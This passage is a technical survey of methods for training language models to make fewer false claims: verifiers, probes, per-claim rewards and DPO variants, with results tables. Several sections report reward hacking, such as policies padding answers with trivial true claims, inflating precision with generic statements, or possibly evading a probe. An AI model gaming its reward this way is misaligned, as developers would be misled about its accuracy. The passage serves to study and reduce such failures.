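| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in physics in 1903. | Supported |
| Marie Curie won a second Nobel Prize in 1911. | Supported |
| Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize was for medicine. | Not supported |

The factual precision is 5/6, or 83 per cent.

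Min and colleagues write the score of an answer $y$ as

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

Here $A_y$ is the list of claims in the answer and $C$ is the source of evidence. A model's FActScore is the average of $f$ over the prompts it answers. The definition assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they meet these conditions fairly well.

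### How closely the programs match people

Min and colleagues tested their program against human fact-checkers. They asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, a chatbot with a search engine, for biographies of 183 people, and hired freelancers to judge every claim against English Wikipedia. The biographies averaged between 26 and 41 claims, depending on the chatbot, and each cost $4 to check. InstructGPT scored 42.5 per cent, ChatGPT 58.3 per cent and PerplexityAI 71.5 per cent. When two people checked the same biography, they agreed on 96, 90 and 88 per cent of the claims respectively.

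The automatic version retrieves five passages from the person's Wikipedia page and prompts a language model to judge whether the claim is true or false. Min and colleagues report that its scores differ from the human scores by less than 2 percentage points. That is the difference between averages over many biographies, and no single variant of the program achieved it for all three chatbots. The table shows two variants' results on ChatGPT's biographies. F1 measures how well they found the individual claims people had marked as unsupported.

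| Model that judges the claims | Estimated score (people gave 58.3%) | F1 on unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 65.1% | 77.8–80.2 depending on variant; 80.2 for this one |
| A small Llama model, plus a test of how well Wikipedia's text predicts the claim's words | 58.7% | 70.5 |

ChatGPT was more accurate on single claims, but most of its mistakes were accepting claims that Wikipedia didn't support, which raised the average. The Llama variant made more mistakes, but they went in both directions, so they largely cancelled out.

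An accurate average is enough to compare two finished models, but claim-level training uses the individual verdicts, so a lenient verifier rewards the policy for false claims. ChatGPT's F1 also fell from 87.5 on InstructGPT's biographies to 65.8 on PerplexityAI's, partly because PerplexityAI made fewer unsupported claims, and rare errors are harder to find without false alarms. Verifiers would have the same problem with newer, more accurate models.

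SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) replaces the fixed Wikipedia page with Google Search. According to *HalluLens* (2025), it uses GPT-3.5-turbo to check answers to LongFact, a set of questions that call for long factual answers. SAFE can check claims about recent events and topics that Wikipedia covers poorly, but its verdict on a claim can change if the search results change.

*FactAlign* (2024) followed SAFE's procedure but searched Wikipedia instead of Google to save money. The two versions' counts of supported claims had a correlation of 0.93, and their counts of unsupported claims had a correlation of 0.82. Agreement was therefore weaker on the claims that training would penalise. Even a high correlation between counts doesn't show that both versions rejected the same claims.

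VeriScore, a later verifier, also searches Google, and it is slow. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) found that the original program took about 2 minutes per answer, or 111 days for 80,000 answers checked one after another. They cut this to less than 5 seconds per answer, or less than 5 days in total, by sending the requests for all sentences, searches and claims in parallel. This requires running many copies of a 70-billion-parameter model at once, so the cost doesn't fall in proportion to the time.

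### Ranking answers or rewarding tokens

FactTune, a 2023 method, used automatic scores to choose between whole answers. Chen and colleagues at Meta describe this line of work as offline training, in which a program such as FActScore supplies the preferences and DPO trains the model on the resulting pairs.

The Meta researchers built a similar training set as a baseline for their own method. A model wrote 10 answers to each of about 4,000 questions, and VeriScore checked every answer. For each question, a program picked the two answers with the largest gap in factual precision. The gap had to exceed 10 percentage points, and the answers had to be within about 10 per cent of each other in length, which left about 3,700 pairs. Without the length rule, DPO made the model write much shorter answers, because the more accurate answer in a pair was often the shorter one.

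Suppose such a program pairs the Curie biography, which scores 83 per cent, with another six-claim biography that scores 50 per cent. The verifier has produced twelve verdicts, but training uses them only to decide which text is better. The method is simple, though, because all the verification can happen before training starts.

RLFH, a method of "on-policy self-alignment with fine-grained knowledge feedback", keeps the location of each verdict by mapping it back to the tokens that express the statement. It then uses the verdicts as rewards for those tokens in reinforcement learning. "On-policy" means that the current policy generates the answers. In the biography, RLFH would penalize the words about medicine and separately reward the claims about Curie's birth.

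RLFH did poorly in an independent comparison, though on a task it was not designed for. In *Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained four small models with RLFH and tested them on short factual questions without access to documents. Average accuracy over five sets of questions rose by 1 percentage point for one model and fell by 0.6 to 3.1 points for the other three. RLFH aims to balance truthfulness with informativeness, but this test counted only correct final answers. The researchers were also comparing RLFH with their own method, so the result is weak evidence of how well RLFH reduces false statements in long answers.

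Verification can take a lot of time. For two of the models in the comparison, a training run with RLFH took nearly 19 hours on average, including the wait for verdicts from a remotely hosted model. CorVer, the method Fan and colleagues propose, took less than 2 hours.

CorVer replaces the verifier with word counts. A small language model picks out the subject and object of each sentence, and an index of Wikipedia returns the number of places where their words occur near each other. The sentence's reward rises in steps from −0.2 for a count of zero to +0.1 for a count of 20 or more. When the researchers checked 700 sentences by hand, 24 per cent of those with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81 per cent of those with a count of at least 20.

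Training with CorVer improved accuracy for all six models on all five sets of questions. However, CorVer also rewards correct final answers, so the gain doesn't come from the counts alone. For one model, Fan and colleagues also used a version of FActScore to check the reasoning before the final answer. The share of supported claims rose only from 83.7 to 85.0 per cent.

### Reading errors from a model's activations

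A model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, can contain information about whether a claim is true, even when the model states the claim confidently. A small classifier called a probe can learn to read that information. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes on Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, to avoid running a web search for every claim during training.

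The probes still learned from a search-based verifier. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much more capable model, extracted nearly 5 million names, dates and other checkable details from Gemma's long answers and looked them up on the web. It found 65 per cent supported and 23 per cent unsupported, and the rest lacked a clear verdict. The researchers then trained four probes:

- One finds where each checkable detail begins and ends.
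- One estimates the probability that the detail is false.
- One scores attempts to correct a false detail.
- One scores attempts to withdraw it.

When the second probe flags a claim, the policy gets a separate prompt to keep, correct or withdraw it. In the Curie biography, a good correction would say that the 1911 prize was for chemistry, and a good withdrawal would say that the model isn't sure which field the prize was in. The policy writes 32 responses for each flagged claim, the relevant probe scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the better ones more likely. Gemma itself also checks that the responses are readable and specific.

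Unlike the other methods, this one rewards the policy's response to an alarm rather than the tokens of the original claim, so any improvement in the first draft is a side effect.

The table shows the average number of unsupported claims per answer, out of about 60 claims. The totals in the last two rows, calculated from the published results, subtract errors that the model corrected or withdrew and add true claims that it wrongly changed.

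| System | Unsupported claims per answer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, without probes | 15.8 | 10% |
| Original model, with probes and corrections | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained model, with probes and corrections | 7.4 | 58% |

Prasad and colleagues report the 58 per cent as their main result, but it applies only if the probes keep running while the model answers. The system then inserts each correction into the text before the model continues, which seems to make the model more careful with later claims. The last row also uses the best of 32 attempts at each correction, though a single attempt does almost as well. A developer who trained the model this way and then removed the probes would get the 10 per cent reduction. The trained model made as many claims as the original, so that reduction didn't come from saying less.

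The probes were less accurate in use than in validation. In validation, the error probe had an AUC of 0.94, meaning it would rank a random false detail above a random true one 94 per cent of the time. In the final tests, 85 per cent of the details it flagged were errors, but it found only 56 per cent of all errors. The task was harder there because the probe relied on another probe to locate details, and because it read the trained model's activations instead of the original's.

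Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,000, or about 90 times as much. That comparison leaves out the cost of training the two reward probes, for which Gemini graded about 660,000 corrections and withdrawals. At the same price of $35 per thousand searches, this grading would add about $23,000, making the first training run about 13 times cheaper than with Gemini. Later runs could save more by reusing the probes.

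TokenHD also detects errors without looking anything up, but it is a separate language model that reads the finished text, not a probe of the policy's activations. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained versions with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters to estimate the probability of an error at each token. Four other models labeled the training data by marking mistakes in solutions to math problems.

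On a standard set of mathematics problems, the largest version reached an F1 of 64.6 on solutions that contained errors, up from 49.5 before this training. In correct solutions, it left 98.7 per cent of tokens unflagged. These figures measure agreement with GPT-5 and o3, two stronger OpenAI models that supplied the reference labels. On two sets of programming problems, F1 was only 49 and 41, but adding programming examples to the training data raised it to 74 and 70.

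TokenHD labels each token, as token-level rewards require. But mistakes in a calculation, like insults, can often be detected from the text alone, so the results are weak evidence that such a detector could replace a fact-checker. They also don't show what a policy would learn from the scores, since they only measure detection.

### How verifiers go wrong

Min and colleagues took 30 unsupported claims about little-known people and searched the rest of the web to see how often a verifier would reject a true claim because Wikipedia doesn't mention it. Three had support elsewhere. One said that Hibo Wardere had published a memoir, and the researchers found the book on Google Books. Evidence can also be on a Wikipedia page other than the person's own. The article on the newspaper *Românul* lists Zamfir Arbore among its staff, but his own article doesn't mention this, and a human checker marked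 the claim as unsupported. The automatic version searches only the person's own page, so it would probably make the same mistake. A policy trained on such verdicts would learn to avoid obscure facts even when it could state them correctly.

If sources contradict each other, as the passages about French aid to the American Revolution did, the verifier's verdict can depend on which passage it retrieves.

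How a program splits a sentence into claims can change the score even if every verdict is right. One sentence in the FActScore data says that the singer Ylona Garcia appeared in various television shows, and names three. The annotators' list contains eight claims. Four are supported: that she appeared in various shows, that she appeared in *ASAP*, that *ASAP* is a television show, and what its initials stand for. Her appearances in the other two shows are unsupported, and the claims that those are television shows count as irrelevant. The sentence therefore scores 50 per cent. It would score 33 per cent if the list contained only her three named appearances.

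The human annotators split 18 per cent of the claims that InstructGPT produced and merged 34 per cent. Splitting matters even more in reinforcement learning, because a policy rewarded for each supported claim can score higher by adding trivial ones.

A language model may also judge a claim by how plausible it sounds, even when given the evidence. When Min and colleagues tested the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, a model with access to his Wikipedia page accepted it, although the page describes him as a Canadian architect. The researchers attribute the mistake to an association between names and nationalities. Fan and colleagues raise the related concern that the policy and the verifier may have learned from similar data and share the same gaps. The verifier would then be least likely to detect the mistakes the policy makes most naturally.

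CorVer avoids that problem by not asking a language model for a verdict, but it depends even more on wording. It discards the relation between subject and object and keeps only their words. The false claim "Marie Curie was born in Paris" would probably earn the highest reward, because Curie worked in Paris and the two names often occur together.

### How a policy adapts to its verifier

Training can make a verifier's mistakes more damaging. In *Features as Rewards*, the original Gemma kept its claim about 38 per cent of the time when the probe wrongly flagged it, but after training it almost never did. The reward never favoured keeping a flagged claim, so the model learned to correct or withdraw whatever the probe flagged. Because the probe raised about one false alarm per answer, the trained model regularly changed or withdrew true claims.

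The consequences can spread through an answer. In one test, the trained model was discussing *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case, when it wrongly said that it knew of no such case. It then alternated between describing the case and denying that it knew of it. Prasad and colleagues found this kind of breakdown in about 3 per cent of answers.

A policy might also learn to write false claims that the verifier fails to detect. Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by computing rewards from the activations of the original model, which stayed fixed while the policy changed. When the corrections did not enter the text, the error probe detected about 62 per cent of the original model's unsupported claims and 61 per cent of the trained model's. This suggests that the policy hadn't learned to evade the probe, at least over 360 training steps. TokenHD, by contrast, was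 less accurate on another model's text, a problem that Wu and colleagues feared for their reward models. Its F1 on mathematics fell from 64.6 to 41.4 when the solutions came from Gemini 2.0 Flash instead of the model that had written its training examples.

Training with a poor verifier can make a model less accurate. In an earlier version of their project, Prasad and colleagues used Gemma's own written ratings as the reward, and the policy made more false claims after training. The ratings also did worse than the probes at selecting among 256 attempts to deal with an error. Attempts selected by rating fixed or properly withdrew 22 per cent of the errors, compared with 34 per cent for those selected by the probes. Gemma's activations evidently contained information about accuracy that was missing from its written ratings.

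### Separate checkers for training and evaluation

Because of these risks, it matters whether the same verifier was used to train and test a model. Meta's researchers trained with their fast version of VeriScore and evaluated with the original. They report that, with a reward that also counted detail and relevance, hallucination rates fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points on six sets of questions. They treat testing with the original as partial evidence that the model hadn't simply adapted to one version of the verifier. The evidence is only partial because both versions extract claims, search Google and use a language model to reach verdicts in much the same way, so they may well miss the same types of false claims.

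Prasad and colleagues used Gemini both to label the probes' training data and to grade the final answers. They checked more than 500 labels by hand, but don't report how many were wrong. Fan and colleagues had the most independent test of the three, since they trained partly on word counts and evaluated by matching final answers to an answer key, but this method can't check whether the rest of a long answer is true.

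Meta has released its training code, its data and the faster version of VeriScore, so other researchers can examine the verifier and repeat the experiment. All three projects describe research models, and they don't show which factuality checks developers use to train commercial assistants.

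## When the criteria conflict: weights, length and gaming the score

Developers would have to decide how much weight to give accuracy relative to relevance and completeness even if the verifier never made a mistake. A policy can avoid false statements by copying whole passages, which makes its answers less relevant, or by saying very little, which makes them less complete.

Wu and colleagues trained their model with three different relevance weights, keeping the weights for factuality and completeness at 0.5 and 0.3. The table gives the reward models' average scores on the test questions, which show how sharply these criteria can conflict.

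| Relevance weight | Average length (tokens) | Factuality | Relevance | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 75 | 0.760 | 0.637 | −0.231 |
| 0.3 | 99 | 0.816 | 0.513 | 0.139 |
| 0.2 | 110 | 0.860 | 0.425 | 0.241 |

The factuality weight was the same in all three versions, but the factuality score varied by 10 points. With a relevance weight of 0.4, the score was barely above the supervised model's 0.749 and below ordinary preference RLHF's 0.781. Raising the relevance weight by 0.1 therefore removed most of the gain in factuality.

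Wu and colleagues attribute this to the relevance model penalising background information. A high relevance weight leads the policy to answer directly instead of quoting the passages, and its direct answers contain more mistakes. They read 30 sets of answers, and 24 fitted this pattern. The top factuality score, 0.860, still needs some caution. It means that the factuality model flags only 14 per cent of sentences, which is below its usual rate of false alarms, so some of the increase probably comes from copying the passages more closely.

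The criteria also conflicted during training. The factuality reward rose steadily, but the relevance reward rose for about 250 steps and then fell, while the completeness reward fell at first and then rose.

### Removing one reward model

Wu and colleagues also trained versions without one of the three reward models and scored them on the development questions.

| Training | Average length (tokens) | Factuality | Relevance | Completeness |
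|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 97 | 0.735 | 0.514 | 0.065 |
| All three reward models | 102 | 0.825 | 0.516 | 0.266 |
| Without relevance | 179 | 0.771 | 0.249 | 0.742 |
| Without factuality | 78 | 0.640 | 0.716 | −0.177 |
| Without completeness | 94 | 0.799 | 0.565 | 0.123 |

Without the relevance model, the policy copied so much from the passages that its answers came close to the 200-token limit. Without the factuality model, it tended to answer directly, ignore the passages and make things up. Its factuality score ended up well below the supervised model's, so reinforcement learning on the other two criteria seems to have made it less accurate.

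Lowering the relevance weight raised the factuality score, but removing the relevance model reduced it from 0.825 to 0.771. The factuality model may be unreliable on the resulting answers, because it had no training labels for sentences whose only fault was irrelevance.

One of the printed examples asks how much it cost to raise the *Costa Concordia*, a cruise ship that ran aground off Tuscany in 2012. The passages give no separate figure for raising the ship. They say that the whole disaster cost about $2 billion, including compensation, refloating, towing and scrapping. The four versions answered as follows:

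- **All three reward models:** The answer describes the accident and then copies the sentence about the total cost.
- **Without relevance:** The answer recounts the salvage operation in detail and gives the total cost twice.
- **Without factuality:** The answer is a single sentence, which says that raising the ship cost about $2 billion.
- **Without completeness:** The answer gives the total cost but leaves out the accident. It also says that the ship was delivered in May 2009, which is the date the passages give for a sister ship, the *Costa Pacifica*.

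Only the third answer responds to exactly what the user asked, but it is wrong. The relevance model can't detect the error because its input doesn't include the passages.

### How the reward formula affects length

Wu and colleagues don't discuss how summing the rewards affects length, but their formula implies that a policy can increase its total reward by adding safe sentences. A true but irrelevant sentence without commas adds 0.2 to the total with the standard weights, 0.3 with a relevance weight of 0.2 and 0.5 without the relevance model. This probably contributed to the long answers, though the completeness reward also favours copying more of the passages.

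The formula can reward a false sentence. The false answer about the *Costa Concordia* contains one comma, so it counts as two sub-sentences. If the relevance model labels both relevant, the sentence earns 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.5 = +0.1. A true version would earn +1.1, so training still favours the true answer when the policy can produce it. But when it can't, a relevant guess can score better than leaving the sentence out.

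Averaging creates the opposite incentive. Suppose one answer contains 4 true claims and 1 false one, and a longer answer contains 9 true claims and 3 false ones:

| Reward | 4 true, 1 false | 9 true, 3 false |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 for each true claim and subtract 1 for each false one | 3 | 6 |
| Share of claims that are true | 80% | 75% |

The longer answer gets the higher total reward, although it contains three times as many false claims. Adding a claim raises the expected total whenever the claim is more likely to be true than false. It raises the expected average only if the claim is more likely to be true than the claims already in the answer, so averaging encourages the model to stop early.

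Neither ranking is always right. The longer answer adds five true claims and two false ones. Two errors may be acceptable in exchange for the extra information in a list of films to watch, but not in advice about medicines.

### Rewarding detail without rewarding padding

Chen and colleagues at Meta found that a model rewarded only for factual precision could score well by writing short answers. Rewarding the number of true claims as well encouraged padding. When asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version of the model said that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

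Their solution was a reward with three parts:

$$R(y \mid x) = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}(y \succ y_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $F$ is the number of claims that VeriScore finds supported and $T$ is the total number of claims. The first term is roughly factual precision. The second rewards detail with diminishing returns, so going from 4 supported claims to 9 adds as much as going from 9 to 19. The last term adds $\mu$ if a language model rates the answer above one from the original model, $y_{\text{ref}}$. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead.

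The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different versions of this reward. The table shows averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often OpenAI's GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
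| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The second version of the reward produced the best precision and the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues found that the model had inflated both factual measures by making general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. A developer who looked only at the factual measures would have chosen this model.

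Surprisingly, rewarding precision alone didn't make the answers less detailed than the original model's. One reason may be the extra 1 in the denominator, which gives an answer with a single true claim and no false ones a score of 1/2, while one with ten true claims and no false ones scores 10/11. The extra 1 also reverses the ranking of the two example answers, with the shorter one scoring 4/6 = 0.67 and the longer one 9/13 = 0.69. The effect shrinks as answers grow, so it can't explain much of the increase in detail by itself.

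The model behind Meta's main result, a 23.1-point reduction in hallucination, was trained with rewards for precision and relevance, with the detail weight set to zero. It still made 23 per cent more supported claims than the original model. Adding a small reward for detail produced about four more supported claims per answer, but also two more unsupported ones. Chen and colleagues consider both settings reasonable, depending on whether a developer prefers directness or detail. They used no human judges, so the evidence that answers stayed relevant comes from GPT-4o's preferences.

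#### A fixed cost for every claim

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, propose a method called CURE, which charges the policy for each claim it makes. The model reasons about the question, lists its claims and gives each one a confidence between 0 and 1. For an answer with $N$ claims, the reward in the last stage of training is

$$R(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{N} (z_k - \epsilon)$$

where $z_k$ is 1 if claim $k$ is true and 0 if it is false. With $\epsilon$ set to 0.6, as in the main experiments, a true claim earns 0.4 and a false one costs 0.6. The shorter example answer scores 4 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 1.0, and the longer one scores 9 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.6 = 1.8.

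The penalty $\epsilon$ is easier to interpret than most weights because it works as a threshold. Adding a claim raises the expected reward only if its probability of being true exceeds $\epsilon$. The longer example has seven extra claims, of which five are true, so it scores higher as long as $\epsilon$ is below 5/7, or about 0.71. Adding 1 for a true claim and subtracting 1 for a false one is equivalent to a penalty of 0.5, with every reward doubled. At $\epsilon = 1$, a true claim earns nothing and a false one loses 1, so the policy gains nothing by making any claims. Liu and Wang tried six values from 0 to 1 and found that 0.6 gave the best trade-off between accuracy and recall, while 1 made the model too cautious.

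A fixed penalty doesn't stop a policy from adding trivial claims, since an obviously true claim still earns 0.4. So CURE also checks that the claims are relevant, can be verified and match the model's reasoning. An answer that fails any of these checks or has the wrong format gets a reward of −1, however many of its claims are true.

Liu and Wang report that CURE's accuracy on biographies was 39.9 per cent higher than that of Meta's method, in relative terms. They took Meta's score from its paper, however, and the two teams' measurements differ even for the same untrained Llama model:

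| Test and team | Untrained model | Trained model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, Meta | 25.9% | 47.1% | 21.2 |
| Biographies, CURE | 45.7% | 65.9% | 20.2 |
| LongFact, Meta | 60.0% | 79.4% | 19.4 |
| LongFact, CURE | 74.5% | 90.2% | 15.7 |

CURE removed a larger share of its initial errors than Meta's method did, but Meta's method gained more points, so it isn't clear which works better. Little of CURE's improvement comes from the per-claim penalty. The final stage, which trains the policy with this penalty in the reward, raised accuracy by 1.2 points on biographies and 0.4 on LongFact. On biographies, most of the gain came from the stage before it, which taught the model to give better confidence estimates. On LongFact, that stage added 6.1 points and the initial supervised training added 10.6. Better confidence estimates could help partly because CURE drops claims with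 a confidence below 0.8 before it writes the final answer.

#### A checklist of facts to include

Precision and per-claim penalties depend only on the claims an answer contains, so they don't measure what it leaves out. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, give the policy a checklist for each training question. They ask the untrained model the same question eight times, extract the claims from its answers and check them against Wikipedia. After removing duplicates and unimportant items, they use the supported claims as the checklist. They also train a reward model on the supported and refuted claims to estimate whether a claim is true without looking it up.

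During reinforcement learning, a program marks each checklist item as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. If $C$, $X$ and $M$ are the numbers of items in these three groups, the main part of the reward is

$$\kappa\,\frac{C}{C+X+M} \;+\; \gamma\,\frac{C}{C+X} \;+\; \mu\,\bar{s}$$

The first fraction measures how much of the checklist the answer covers, and the second measures how accurate it is on the items it mentions. The last term, $\bar{s}$, is the average truthfulness score of all the answer's claims, including those outside the checklist. The three weights add up to 1. Smaller terms reward general quality and the right format and penalise excessive length.

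If the checklist has 15 facts, the shorter example answer could cover at most 4 of them and the longer one at most 9. Adding facts that aren't on the list would not raise the first fraction.

Li and colleagues tested different weights on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba. The table shows the model's FActScore and its results on LongWiki, a set of questions that need long answers. Recall on LongWiki compares the number of supported claims in an answer with a target of 32.

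| Coverage, checklist accuracy and truthfulness weights | FActScore | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 46.8% | 0.661 | 0.435 |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 48.8% | 0.678 | 0.424 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 61.2% | 0.681 | 0.552 |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 69.5% | 0.434 | 0.679 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 69.6% | 0.369 | 0.724 |

Rewarding truthfulness alone gave the highest FActScore but cut recall by almost half. The middle setting raised precision by nearly 13 points over training on the checklist alone, without reducing recall. Accuracy and coverage therefore don't always conflict, and recall fell sharply only when coverage was no longer rewarded.

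A simpler reward achieves much of this. In another experiment, Li and colleagues started from a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Training it on FActScore alone raised LongWiki precision from 0.532 to 0.647 but lowered recall from 0.503 to 0.472. When they also rewarded the number of claims, precision was 0.568 and recall was 0.616. Their full method, which includes a checklist, reached 0.597 and 0.663. The checklist probably helped, but rewarding the number of claims accounted for most of the increase in recall.

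The method is also fast, because it needs no searches during reinforcement learning. Scoring an answer took 2 seconds, compared with about 11 for FActScore when both ran many requests in parallel. Preparing the checklists and reward models took another 20 hours, but later runs can reuse them. The main limitation is that the checklist contains only facts that the untrained model produced in its eight attempts, so the policy gets no credit for covering any other important fact.

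### Changing the balance after training

With all these rewards, developers have to choose the weights before training. If they later want more accuracy and less detail, they have to train another model. The usual goal is a collection of models to choose from, all on the Pareto front, where no model can improve on one criterion without getting worse on another.

Multi-objective DPO makes such a collection cheaper to produce. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, first train reward models for the additional criteria. They then train the policy on preference pairs with a modified DPO loss. With weight $\alpha$ on people's overall preferences and $1-\alpha$ on factuality, the loss is

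$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\,\Delta - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\big(r_{\text{fact}}(x,y_w) - r_{\text{fact}}(x,y_l)\big)\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the same difference in log probability ratios as in ordinary DPO. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and training has just begun, so $\Delta$ is 0. If the preferred answer scores 1 point higher for factuality than the rejected one, the loss is 1.31. If it scores 1 point lower, the loss is 0.31. Training pushes nearly three times as hard towards the preferred answer in the first case as in the second.

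In theory, this loss has the same best policy as reinforcement learning on the weighted sum of rewards. Zhou and colleagues tested it on QA-Feedback by combining overall preferences with relevance, factuality or completeness, one at a time. They report that it matched or outperformed existing methods across this task and a safety task, and used a third as much computing as multi-objective reinforcement learning. But the method still trains a separate model for every choice of weights, and it compares whole answers, so it doesn't use the location of an error.

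Averaging models avoids some of that training. A developer trains one model for each criterion from the same starting point, then averages their parameters in the desired proportions. Changing the balance requires only a new average. The averaged model may not match one trained on the corresponding weighted reward. Zhou and colleagues tried averaging only on the safety task. People had compared answers for that task separately on helpfulness and harmlessness, so the researchers could use DPO to train a model on each.

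Best-of-n sampling can apply new weights without changing the model, by choosing the answer with the highest weighted total. But it takes more compute, because every extra answer has to be generated and scored.

CURE also lets users set how much confidence a claim needs to stay in the answer. A higher threshold removes more errors but also more true claims. How well this works depends on the confidence estimates, which are far from perfect. On FactBench, a set of questions likely to produce errors, a randomly chosen true claim had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

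### Who chooses the weights, and what weights can't express

The researchers chose the weights in these experiments. Wu and colleagues suggest that separate reward models could give users more control, for example in educational tools. In practice, though, users could choose only among the versions a developer had trained.

Weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, which Li and colleagues call optimal, gave a better FActScore than weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, but slightly lower win rates on both sets of questions for which they report win rates. Which setting is better depends on how much a developer values accuracy compared with the judge's overall preference.

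Criteria with equal weights can also have unequal influence, because some rewards are given more often than others. Wu and colleagues gave relevance and completeness the same weight, 0.3, but an answer with eight sub-sentences gets eight relevance rewards and only one for completeness. It can gain or lose 2.4 points for relevance, while raising its completeness score from 0.266 to 0.742, the average reached without the relevance model, would add only 0.14.

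A more basic problem is that good performance on one criterion can make up for bad performance on another. With the standard weights, a true and relevant sentence earns +0.8 and a false but relevant one earns −0.2, so one true sentence offsets four false ones if none of them contains a comma. Raising the factuality weight changes how many false sentences a true one can offset, but it doesn't set a minimum standard of accuracy.

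Suppose a developer can choose among three policies, each scored from 0 to 1 for accuracy and completeness:

| Policy | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Talkative | 0.2 | 0.9 |

If the developer requires at least 0.4 on both criteria, only the balanced policy qualifies. But it never has the highest weighted average. For any weights that add up to 1, it averages 0.5, while at least one of the other policies averages 0.55 or more.

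A minimum standard needs a separate rule, such as rejecting any answer in which fewer than 90 per cent of the claims are true. CURE uses this kind of rule for relevance and format, but not for accuracy. Hierarchical rewards similarly count one criterion only after another has reached a threshold.

Thresholds can make learning harder. An answer that just misses the threshold gets the same reward as one that misses it by a lot, and if every answer in a GRPO group fails, they all have an advantage of zero and the policy learns nothing from them. CURE reduces this risk by training the model to pass its checks before training it for accuracy.

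The size of the penalty also matters. With a penalty of 0.6 per claim, an acceptable answer with one true claim and three false ones scores 0.4 − 1.8 = −1.4, which is worse than the −1 for failing the checks. When the policy knows little about a question, it could therefore score higher by writing an irrelevant or badly formatted answer than by making an honest but inaccurate attempt.

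## Assigning credit to the right sentence or claim

The weights determine the size of the penalty for an error, but the training method also has to determine which words receive it. Meta's method checks an answer claim by claim but averages the verdicts into one score, so the true and false claims in the Curie biography would all get the same advantage.

A method therefore has two levels of detail, the unit it checks and the unit it updates. When it updates a larger unit than it checks, training discards information the verifier has already produced. This may not always matter much. Zhang describes giving every token the same advantage as a crude approximation that still works for shorter outputs. Experiments between 2024 and 2026 give some idea of how much a policy improves when training uses the location of each error.

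### Leaving sentences out of a comparison

DPO raises the probability of everything in the preferred answer, including its mistakes. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, kept the pairs of answers but dropped the sentences that would teach the wrong lesson. Their method relies on the fact that an answer's log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its sentences. For sentence $s_i$, let

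$$d_i = \log \frac{\pi(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}$$

This measures how much more likely the sentence has become since training began, given the prompt and the sentences before it. Ordinary DPO adds up $d_i$ over every sentence in each answer. Mask-DPO uses only some of them:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \sum_{i \in T_w} d_i \;-\; \beta \sum_{j \in F_l} d_j\right)$$

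Here $T_w$ is the set of true sentences in the preferred answer, and $F_l$ is the set of false sentences in the rejected one. The loss omits false sentences in the preferred answer and true sentences in the rejected answer.

Suppose two answers about the atmosphere both correctly say that nitrogen is the most common gas and wrongly say that carbon dioxide is third, but the rejected answer contains further mistakes. Ordinary DPO pushes the probability of each shared sentence up in the preferred answer and down in the rejected one, so the effects largely cancel. Mask-DPO pushes the nitrogen sentence only up and the carbon dioxide sentence only down, so the model can learn from an error that both answers contain.

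However, leaving a sentence out of the loss is weaker than penalising it. If the carbon dioxide sentence appears only in the preferred answer, Mask-DPO does nothing to make it less likely. The sentence also stays in the context, so the policy is trained to write true sentences after a false one.

Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 8,046 questions. The model wrote several answers to each, and ANAH-v2, a model trained to detect hallucinations, judged every sentence. A program then paired the answer that had the highest share of true sentences with the one that had the lowest. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy with ordinary DPO. The table shows the results on 177 test questions about topics not covered in training.

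| Training | True sentences (ANAH-v2) | False sentences (ANAH-v2) | Score from ANAH-v2 | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 461 | 476 | 49.19% | 19.43% |
| Ordinary DPO | 447 | 206 | 68.44% | 23.43% |
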